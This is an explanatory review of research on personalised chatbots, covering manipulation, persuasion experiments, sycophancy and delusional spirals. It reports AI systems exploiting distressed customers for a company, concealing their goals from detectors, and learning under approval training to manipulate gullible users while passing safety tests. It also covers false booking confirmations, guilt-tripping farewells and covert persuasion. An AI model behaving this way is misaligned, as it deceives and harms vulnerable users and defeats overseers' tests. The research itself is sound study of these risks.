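Across nine open models, the share of replies that used a customer's disclosed situation to push the company's option was 10.4 percentage points higher for customers in money trouble than for the comparison group, and 6.7 points higher for those in emotional distress. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to know a lot. Of the 15 models, all but GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do so. GPT-6.1-sol pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies.

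The intent in this experiment is easy to identify because the researchers wrote it into the prompt. It is harder to infer from the conversation alone, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. When the assistants had instructions to hide their goal, a detector trained on openly stated goals scored 53% at distinguishing instructed from uninstructed pushing, where guessing would score 50%. Training the detector on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%.

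### When training on approval produces the behaviour

Manipulative behaviour can also arise without any such instruction. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained one of Meta's small Llama models to win approval from users simulated by other language models, which also supplied the feedback. Each round of training used new conversations with the updated model.

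The researchers created four settings, and at first harmful replies could win over every simulated user. In therapy-like chats, the model learned to encourage violence or drug use when users wanted to hear that it was fine. When a booking tool failed, the model told customers that the booking had gone through. It also played down the risks of harmful acts that users were considering, and agreed with political views, however extreme.

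The experiment comes closest to personalisation in a second version of the therapy setting, where each user had a background description. Users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while those who seemed independent did not. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and give them this encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that tested the model on typical users would probably have missed the problem, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed it too.

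Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent this behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers decided in advance which users would reward harm and made their gullibility easy to spot. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation where such users exist, but it does not measure how often this happens in practice. Later evidence covers parts of the same process in commercial models. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o used real thumbs-up ratings and made the model more flattering, but OpenAI did not report that it singled out vulnerable users. In a 2026 experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that newer models exploited customers' weaknesses,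 but they measured this only as a response to a company's goal. Neither case shows a commercial chatbot learning from ratings alone to pick out gullible users.

Williams and colleagues let the 2024 model write out private reasoning before it replied. They found that this reasoning mostly served to justify whatever training had rewarded, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone, even where it reads like a plan. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, quotes what appears to be one passage of this reasoning, a proposal to make something sound like "a necessary evil" and leave out its negative consequences.

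*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that a model can manipulate without intending to, because manipulation can emerge from design choices and training. Klenk examines such choices by asking whether the designers of a meditation app would have sent the same notifications even if these gave users no reason to meditate. The same question applies to training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. This objective would reward a pleasing reply whether or not it helped users see what reasons they have, so the people who chose it were careless in Klenk's sense.

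But this test is too broad. The same objective also rewards clear and honest explanations when users like them, and it would be odd to call those manipulative because of how the model was trained. A fair judgement depends on both the objective and whether the reply influences the user by giving them a reason or by getting around the need for one.

### An app that won't say goodbye

Many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell.

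The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app. They found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. They found none in the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

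These conversations took place on new accounts or in fresh chats, so the tactics didn't depend on a long history with the user. De Freitas and colleagues say that some platforms actively exploit farewells, but an audit of replies can't show whether a company asked for this behaviour, rewarded it in training or failed to remove it. On Character.ai, which hosts characters made by its users, the character's creator may also have contributed to it.

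In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. Each received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The companion wasn't personalised beyond the conversation.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
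| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The guilt-inducing plea more than doubled the time people stayed, but neither measured guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Anger helped explain the extra messages, and curiosity explained much of the response to the hint of "one more thing". Of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Participants said goodbye when instructed, so the results may not reflect how people behave when they have a real reason to leave. Guilt may also matter more after months with a companion than after 15 minutes.

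Klenk's definition fits the plea best, because the plea gives the user no reason to stay and the company behind the app has a commercial motive to use whatever keeps people there. Noggle would call the plea manipulation if its designers believed that leaving harmed nobody and the guilt was therefore misplaced. The pressure is plain to see, so Susser and colleagues face the same difficulty as with Janice's father. They could answer that the commercial purpose is hidden, as with the bribed officials and the cigarette warnings. This answer works for users who think they are comforting a lonely companion, but not for those who know why the company wants them to stay.

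Hidden influence matters more for the curiosity hook. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 70 out of 100 after the plea, 46 after a neutral reply and 43 after the hook. The difference between the hook and the neutral reply was not significant, although readers recognised the hook as more manipulative. A company could therefore use the hook, which held people longest, with little risk of losing them.

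### A chatbot that echoes its user's politics

Suppose a chatbot infers that a user is conservative and tells her that a conservative tax policy is obviously right, when it would have told a socialist the opposite. This looks like political microtargeting. Susser and colleagues call the methods of Cambridge Analytica, a political advertising firm, manipulative because the firm tailored messages to each voter's weaknesses without voters knowing how. They add that the firm's actual influence is uncertain.

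Cambridge Analytica wanted to change how people voted, whereas a chatbot that echoes a user's opinions may have no political goal. In the Williams experiment, agreement with users' politics increased during training because it earned approval. If the chatbot manipulates the user, it gains her approval or keeps her as a customer, and if her views harden, that is a side effect.

Whether the chatbot manipulates the user depends largely on whether it presents her own premises as an impartial conclusion. That would mislead her about why she is getting the answer, though Susser and colleagues would still ask whether anyone intended it. Noggle's definition is hard to apply because it depends on what the influencer sincerely thinks, and a model that tells each side it is right may have no settled view to compare with its answer. Under Klenk's definition, repeating the user's views only because this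 pleases her would be manipulative, but starting from her concerns and giving her an argument she can assess would not.

### A chatbot that encourages a goal its user chose

Now suppose Nadia, the fictional nurse, tells her chatbot that she wants to stop smoking so that she can go hiking with her daughter. She asks it to remind her of this goal when she is tempted. One evening she writes that she is about to buy cigarettes, and the chatbot reminds her about hiking with her daughter.

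The reminder uses personal information at a weak moment to change what Nadia does, yet it is not manipulation under any of the three definitions. She asked for it, so nothing is hidden, and it reveals a reason she has. Noggle discusses a similar case, in which a psychologist uses conditioning to align a patient's desires with what the patient believes there is reason to do. He calls this therapy, even though conditioning bypasses reasoning.

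The verdict would change if the company found that daily messages about her daughter kept Nadia subscribed, and went on sending them long after she had stopped smoking. The words could be identical, but the company would now be choosing them for their effect on its revenue, and Nadia would be wrong about why she was receiving them. An auditor who saw only her conversations would have trouble telling the two versions apart.

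### Does serving a user's own values respect autonomy?

Nadia's case supports a wider argument for personalisation. Shared defaults may apply standards that users reject, whereas a chatbot that relies on users' own values helps them act for reasons they recognise as theirs. This is close to what Susser and colleagues mean by autonomy. They think an autonomous person treats their own reasons as authoritative, even though nobody is free from influence. A chatbot that serves its user's values would then respect autonomy better than one with shared defaults.

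The usual reply distinguishes several meanings of "the user's own values". Nadia's momentary preference is for a cigarette. Her considered value, the one she would stand by after thinking clearly, is to stop smoking. Her interests are whatever is good for her, including things she has never thought about. Ratings and clicks mostly record momentary preferences, so a chatbot trained on them can please her every evening and still work against what she cares about. Noggle similarly describes temptation as a strong desire to do something other than what one believes one has most reason to do.

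This reply is convincing against a company that treats a thumbs-up as proof of consent, but much less helpful as a guide to what a chatbot should do instead. A chatbot has to infer its users' considered values, which lets a company with something to sell decide what they "really" want. An older commitment also isn't always the truer one. If Nadia decides during a terrible week that quitting can wait, she may be giving in to temptation or she may have reconsidered, and the chatbot can't tell which from a stored note about her goal.

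Influence may be manipulative even when it serves a person's interests. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who know that you worry about your weight and secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol, so that you won't drink that evening. Susser and colleagues consider this manipulation even though you agree that not drinking is the better choice. A chatbot that covertly steered people towards their own good would be open to the same charge.

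The distinction also assumes that considered values exist independently of the chatbot. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which long use gradually turns a system's objectives into the user's own preferences. Someone whose values had changed in this way might sincerely endorse them on reflection, so asking what the user would endorse would not reveal the problem. One would need to know how the values had changed and whether the user had been given reasons to examine.

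Even a perfect account of a user's values would not cover other people's interests. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Martin, the other invented user, may believe on careful reflection that adults owe their relatives nothing. A chatbot that helps him live by that principle may respect his autonomy, but his sister could still fairly complain about the advice.

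## How far can a chatbot that knows its user change that user's views?

A conversation with a chatbot can change people's minds, sometimes by a lot, but that doesn't mean the chatbot's knowledge of them is responsible. If Y is people's average agreement with a claim after the conversation, there are two effects to measure:

effect of the chatbot = Y(chatbot without personal data) − Y(no persuasion)

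effect of the personal data = Y(chatbot with personal data) − Y(chatbot without it)

Fears about personalised persuasion mostly concern the second effect, but many of the figures quoted to support them describe the first effect or a mixture of both. The experiments below count any change of view, whether or not the influence was manipulative. Most of them tested attempts to move people away from their existing beliefs, so they provide little evidence about a chatbot that reinforces its user's opinions.

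### A debate experiment and its correction

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate set questions online, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents, human and AI alike, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

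The headline result is that GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. (The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) But the comparison was with human debaters who had no personal data, so the figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over the same human debaters, which was not statistically significant. The contribution of the data is the ratio of the two:

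1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49,

or an increase of about 49%. The original paper reported that this difference was significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that result because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). With only 150 people in each of the two groups, the data are compatible with no benefit from personal information and with more than a doubling of the odds.

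Other researchers have misread the 81.2% figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for instance, reports it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data.

Two further results make it less likely that personal data has a large effect, though they don't rule it out. Human debaters did no better when they had personal details about their opponents. GPT-4's arguments had much the same length, tone and analytical style with or without the data, so any advantage probably came from which arguments it chose.

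### Half a point among 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points, and using personal data added only 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64).

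The researchers tried three ways of using the data, and none increased persuasion by more than a point. The first put the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it into the prompt. The second trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further details, such as age, ideology and party. In the third, a separate model used all of these details to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade the participant most.

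Facts made a bigger difference. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But many of the extra claims were wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved people by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate. Telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

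On this evidence, people have more reason to worry about a chatbot that produces twenty plausible claims in a conversation than about one that knows their age and political party.

### Why the estimates disagree

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT tailor messages to readers' psychological profiles, such as their personality traits, instead of demographic details. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, the tailored messages were significantly more influential than untailored ones.

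These were single messages, however. In a conversation, even a chatbot with no profile of its user can tailor its replies to the objections the user raises, so a profile may add less.

How the model uses what it knows also matters. In the debate experiment, GPT-4 had instructions to use the details "astutely" to craft convincing arguments. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) kept the arguments fixed and changed only their presentation. They asked 407 people in the UK to judge a fictional city's flood-protection budget. Participants read the experts' recommendation, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. With some participants, the assistant openly mentioned their background and then presented the arguments through analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

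When the assistant's tone was neutral, this tailoring made it less persuasive, by 7.1 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. A warm tone with praise and emojis also made it less persuasive. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as one with neither. Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that the analogies diluted the arguments. Once they adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, tailoring alone no longer had a significant effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence against conspicuous personal touches than against choosing arguments to suit the user.

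Akbulut and colleagues found a similar reaction in their five-day study of relationship advice. After the first session, participants with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice than those with an ordinary one. The chatbot in the memory group had nothing to remember yet, but it had instructions to personalise its answers, so those instructions may have put people off. Willingness to take advice rose in every group over the five days, and the group with survey profiles narrowed the gap with the ordinary chatbot group.

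The format of the conversation may also explain some of the disagreement. In the debate experiment, participants had to defend an assigned side, and in most conditions they ended up leaning further towards it. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for the many facts that persuaded people in the British study. Choosing the right argument for the listener might matter more in such short replies.

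Finally, some studies did not compare personalised chatbots with unpersonalised ones. Yazan and colleagues describe four experiments that Hause Lin and co-authors ran on political persuasion. In three of them, every chatbot personalised its answers, and personalisation came out as the most effective strategy in a later analysis. When the fourth experiment added a group without personalised answers, the difference between the groups was not significant.

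The table shows what personal information added in the four experiments that report a figure for it. The outcomes are on different scales, so the sizes can't be compared directly.

| Experiment | Participants | Personal information | Outcome | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues (corrected) | 900 | Six demographic details | Odds of agreeing more with the opponent | +48.7%, not significant |
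| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Opinions and reasons, sometimes demographics | Agreement, 0–100 | +0.43 points |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Work, studies and hobbies | Lost confidence in experts, 100-point scale | −7.1 points with a neutral tone |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Intake survey, or memory of earlier sessions | Willingness to take advice after the first session | −0.41 (survey) and −0.35 (memory) standard deviations |

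A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers use it to compare results from different scales. These experiments suggest that giving a chatbot a few facts about a person adds little to its persuasiveness and can reduce it. They are weaker evidence about a chatbot with years of memories, since the longest experiment lasted five days.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

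People in these experiments agreed to a conversation on a set topic, but in ordinary use a chatbot first needs an opportunity to persuade. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it. Participants could import their preferences from another chatbot and had four weeks to get used to the new one.

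For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used an assistant that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it fit naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The experiment measured how well a familiar assistant can persuade its users, but not how much personal data add, because it did not vary how much the assistant knew about them.

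Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also calculated how many people would switch sides on the question of a $1,500 monthly payment. The open conversation changed support by 21 percentage points in the intended direction, and the covert campaign changed it by one point, which was not distinguishable from zero.

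The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the app. Among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing mention evidently changes views much less than a discussion does.

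Covert persuasion also had drawbacks for the provider. People in the covert persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

A determined company could change users' views more than this. The researchers deliberately restrained the assistant and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade. But the researchers chose an issue on which many Americans have no firm opinion, and views in a heated election would probably be harder to change.

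### From percentage points to people

Imagine a chatbot with ten million adult users, which can raise support for a ballot proposal by three percentage points among those who discuss it. The number of extra supporters on the day of the vote is

N × e × s × r.

N is the number of users, e is the share who have the conversation, s is the rise in support among them, and r is the share of that rise that lasts until the vote. If all 10,000,000 users have the conversation and the effect lasts in full, the chatbot wins over 10,000,000 × 1 × 0.03 × 1 = 300,000 people. If only 5% have it and 40% of the effect lasts, it wins over 10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 6,000. If personal data helped in the same proportion as in the British study (0.43 on top of 9.4), it would add fewer than 300 people to the 6,000.

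Several assumptions could make these numbers badly wrong:

- **Support is not the same as average agreement.** If everyone moves three points on a 100-point scale, it is possible that nobody changes sides. In the basic-income experiment, a move of about half a point on a five-point scale went with a 21-point change in support.
- **The 5% is invented.** Anthropic data cited by Velez and colleagues put elections or voting in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026. That is a share of conversations, however, and the share of people who ever discuss a vote with a chatbot could be much higher.
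- **Effects fade at an uncertain rate.** The 40% comes from GPT-4o, which retained between 36% and 42% of its effect after a month in the British study. A vote might be the next day or a year away.
- **Everyone has to be pushed the same way.** The 21-point change combines supporters whom the chatbot argued out of their view with opponents whom it argued out of theirs. The open conversation moved supporters almost twice as far as opponents, so a company promoting the payment could expect less than the average. Rival chatbots might also push in the other direction.
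- **Opinions have to become votes.** *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, in experiments that included a petition, but signing a petition takes less effort than voting.

A few thousand votes would rarely decide a national election but could decide a close local one. The example also shows that getting people to talk to the chatbot matters far more than knowing their personal details.

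### Moral judgements after a five-minute chat

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift the moral values of 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with the chatbot for five minutes. For four scenarios, it discussed the case and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

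The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five. At exactly five, it chose at random. The chatbot was not personalised beyond this use of the rating, and it had no profile or memory of the participant.

| Conversation | People | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
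| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral subject | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved by half a point towards leniency and by one and a quarter points towards strictness, and both changes lasted at least two weeks. The ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation, although Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed much less consistently.

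The design makes it hard to tell how much of the change lasted. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The researchers checked for this in the neutral conversations, where high ratings did not fall within the first few minutes. This supports an immediate effect of the moral conversation. Over the next two weeks, however, those ratings fell while ratings in the leniency group held steady, which closed part of the gap between the groups. The neutral conversations also didn't discuss the scenario, and five minutes of thinking about it might change a rating even without a push.

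Teng and colleagues found that participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. The ratings are weak evidence because they didn't measure whether participants thought the chatbot had tried to change their minds. People can like a chatbot and still realise that it is trying to persuade them. When Velez and colleagues asked their participants directly about persuasion, those with the covert assistant reported more of it, although most of its conversations never touched on the subject.

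### Advertising and sponsored recommendations

Teng and colleagues mention the arrival of advertising in chatbots such as ChatGPT as one reason to worry about chatbots' influence. A company could use personal data to choose which advertisement to show beside an answer, and users can recognise the advertisement if it is labelled. The company could also use the data to shape what the chatbot recommends in the answer itself, and then users might not know that anyone had paid for the recommendation.

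Jiang and colleagues found in a customer-service experiment that most models will push a company's preferred option when told to. But the customers were fictional, so the experiment can't show how many real people would have followed the advice.

The flood-budget experiment gives some idea of how readily people might change their minds after talking to a chatbot, although it didn't involve selling anything. Among participants who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. Tailoring made no detectable difference to these decisions. The case was fictional and participants had nothing to lose. No group reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so some people may have changed their minds anyway.

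If shopping works the same way, a sponsor has more to gain from changing which product a chatbot recommends than from tailoring the pitch to each user. Commercial steering also avoids the main obstacle that Velez and colleagues faced. Their assistant had to wait for a chance to mention basic income, whereas someone who asks which camera to buy is already seeking a recommendation. The small effect of covert political persuasion is therefore weak evidence that covert advertising would have a small effect too.

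### When a chatbot corrects a false belief

The same persuasive ability can help people. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used personalised conversations with GPT-4 to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) reanalysed their data and reports that, in one experiment, belief fell by about 17 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is a larger effect than the open conversation about basic income had.

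These results are a good reason not to treat all persuasion by chatbots as harmful, but they are weak support for personalisation. As Yazan and colleagues point out, every persuasive conversation in the 2024 experiment was personalised, so it can't show whether an ordinary chatbot would have done as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's written reasons for a belief, this also added less than a point, although such reasons sound more useful than knowing someone's age.

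The chatbots in these trials were also instructed to challenge the user. Chatbots have no such instruction by default, and in the experiments on sycophancy, most models agreed more readily once they had a user's profile. A personalised chatbot may therefore be less likely to challenge a user's false belief, even if it could talk the user out of it.

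## Can an agreeable chatbot distort a user's picture of reality?

Most persuasion experiments pushed people away from what they already believed. An agreeable chatbot can instead make people surer of views they already hold, which is harder to notice because the views themselves stay the same. Researchers have studied this with formal models, a laboratory game, hospital records and logs of real conversations. Few of these studies isolate the effect of a stored profile or memory.

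### How a suspicion becomes a fact

Suppose Martin, the invented user with the angry sister, notices that she has become evasive about their father's bank statements and asks his chatbot whether she might be taking money. The chatbot says his instincts are reasonable and describes how relatives exploit elderly parents. The memory system then saves "Sister is taking money from their father".

A week later, Martin asks how to raise the subject of a care home. The chatbot advises him not to tell his sister yet, given what she has done. Martin takes this as a second opinion and, in his next message, treats the theft as established. He also adds a new suspicion, which the chatbot affirms. Although nobody has looked at a bank statement, the chatbot's advice on several subjects now assumes that the theft happened.

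The loop can also run within one conversation, without a memory feature. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, argues that a model tends to continue a text consistently, so once it has accepted a premise, it becomes less likely to introduce contrary information. Users contribute by asking leading questions, such as how an organisation secretly arranged some event. Du presents no data, but the argument fits the experiments in which memory systems kept a user's mistake and lost the chatbot's objection to it.

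### Five agreements, one opinion

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. For a chatbot's agreement, it is

odds afterwards = odds before × p(agrees | suspicion true) / p(agrees | suspicion false).

Martin starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that his sister is stealing, which is odds of 1 to 4. He assumes the chatbot would agree with a true suspicion 80% of the time and with a false one 40% of the time, so his odds double each time it agrees. But if the chatbot would in fact agree 90% of the time in either case, the ratio of the two rates is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and its agreement should not change his odds.

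| Times the chatbot has agreed | Martin's odds | Martin's confidence | Confidence the agreement justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 20% |

Martin also counts the same opinion several times. Even if the chatbot had judged his first message on its merits, so that its first agreement justified doubling his odds, its next four agreements might only have repeated the saved note. In that case, he should have stopped at 33%.

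An agreeable chatbot's unprompted objection to a user's suspicion is much stronger evidence than its agreement. If it agrees with 95% of true suspicions and 85% of false ones, its agreement multiplies the odds that a suspicion is true by only 1.12 (0.95 / 0.85), while its disagreement divides them by three (0.05 / 0.15). Asking the chatbot to argue the other side doesn't provide the same evidence, because it would do so whether or not the suspicion was true, but it may give the user reasons to check.

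### What the models of delusional spiralling show

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use his case to introduce "delusional spiraling", in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs. They ask whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

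The simulated user wants to know which of two answers is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts by giving each a 50% chance. In each of 100 rounds, she voices one answer as her opinion, picking each with the probability she currently assigns it. The chatbot sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them. With probability π (the rate of sycophancy), it instead reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise, it picks a piece at random and reports it honestly.

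The user assumes every report is honest, so each one multiplies her odds for the answer it supports by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. Once reports for the false answer outnumber those for the true one by twelve, she is more than 99% sure of the false answer. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral.

They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they were significantly more common even when π was 0.1. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half the users ended up certain of the false answer.

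Forcing the chatbot to report only true evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it. The chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way is 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64, so the chatbot can usually find a true fact to support a false belief. A user who was warned that the chatbot might flatter her, and who estimated how often it did, spiralled much less, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery became easier to detect. Torres kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

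These results come from simulations, not a general theorem. They show that a spiral doesn't require irrational thinking, but they can't show how often spirals happen. Chandra and colleagues argue that real people should be no more resistant to spirals than an ideal reasoner. That holds only for people in the simulated user's position, with no source of evidence except the chatbot. A much worse reasoner who mentions the idea to a sceptical friend might do better. The simulated user also begins undecided, and starting with more confidence in the truth lowers the rate of spirals.

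Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, do give a proof, of a related result. Their user has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and tells the chatbot a hypothesis chosen in proportion to how probable it now seems. An unbiased chatbot would return new evidence from the world. A sycophantic one returns evidence, d₁, of the kind one would expect if the user's hypothesis were true. The user updates as though d₁ came from the world. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might have named and the evidence the chatbot might have returned, the result for any hypothesis h is

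average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

A large group of such users therefore gets no closer to the truth on average, but as the conversation continues, each user becomes surer of whichever hypothesis they happened to name.

### A guessing game with an ordinary chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction on 557 people, who tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "add two each time". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another sequence that was meant to fit the rule. None of the chatbots had a profile or memory of the participant.

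| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Left to the ordinary chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Users of the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, even though the ordinary chatbot had no instruction to agree. It could mislead users without stating anything false, because a sequence like 8-10-12 fits both "add two" and the real rule. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised users enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to give, and 11.8% of users found the rule. The choice of examples seems to have misled users more than flattery did.

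The difference in discovery between sequences that contradicted the guess and sequences that fitted it was not statistically significant. People in the random group were the most likely to leave without giving a final rating (16%, against 2% in the group whose guesses were confirmed), which may have affected the comparison of confidence. The whole study took about five minutes. People may hold a belief about their family or their health more firmly than a guess about numbers, or look harder for other evidence.

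### The loop in real chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. The users or their families had reported psychological harm, and many of the users came from a support group. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusions, without ordinary conversations for comparison, so these percentages describe bad cases rather than typical chatbot use.

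Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to estimate who was influencing whom. An LLM labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. A statistical model then predicted each label:

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + influence of the speaker's own earlier messages + influence of the other party's earlier messages.

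In Mehta and colleagues' model, each delusional message adds to an influence on later messages, which then fades at a rate estimated from the logs. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect lost more than three-quarters of its strength after one turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first and faded more slowly. When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's effect on users from the model, its predictions became significantly worse, which counts against the idea that the chatbots merely echoed people who were becoming deluded anyway.

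The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which averaged 1.09 log-odds, enough to roughly triple the odds of another delusional message. The chatbot's influence on the user averaged 0.38, which raises the odds by about half. In these logs, the chatbot's consistency with itself did more to keep a delusion going than its mirroring of the user, which public discussion mostly blames. A memory feature could carry that consistency into new conversations, though the study didn't test this.

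Better prediction does not prove causation, because something outside the chat, such as lack of sleep or a developing illness, could have affected what users wrote and therefore how the chatbot answered. The labels are also rough, since human raters disagreed with the LLM on about a third of the user messages it had labelled as delusional.

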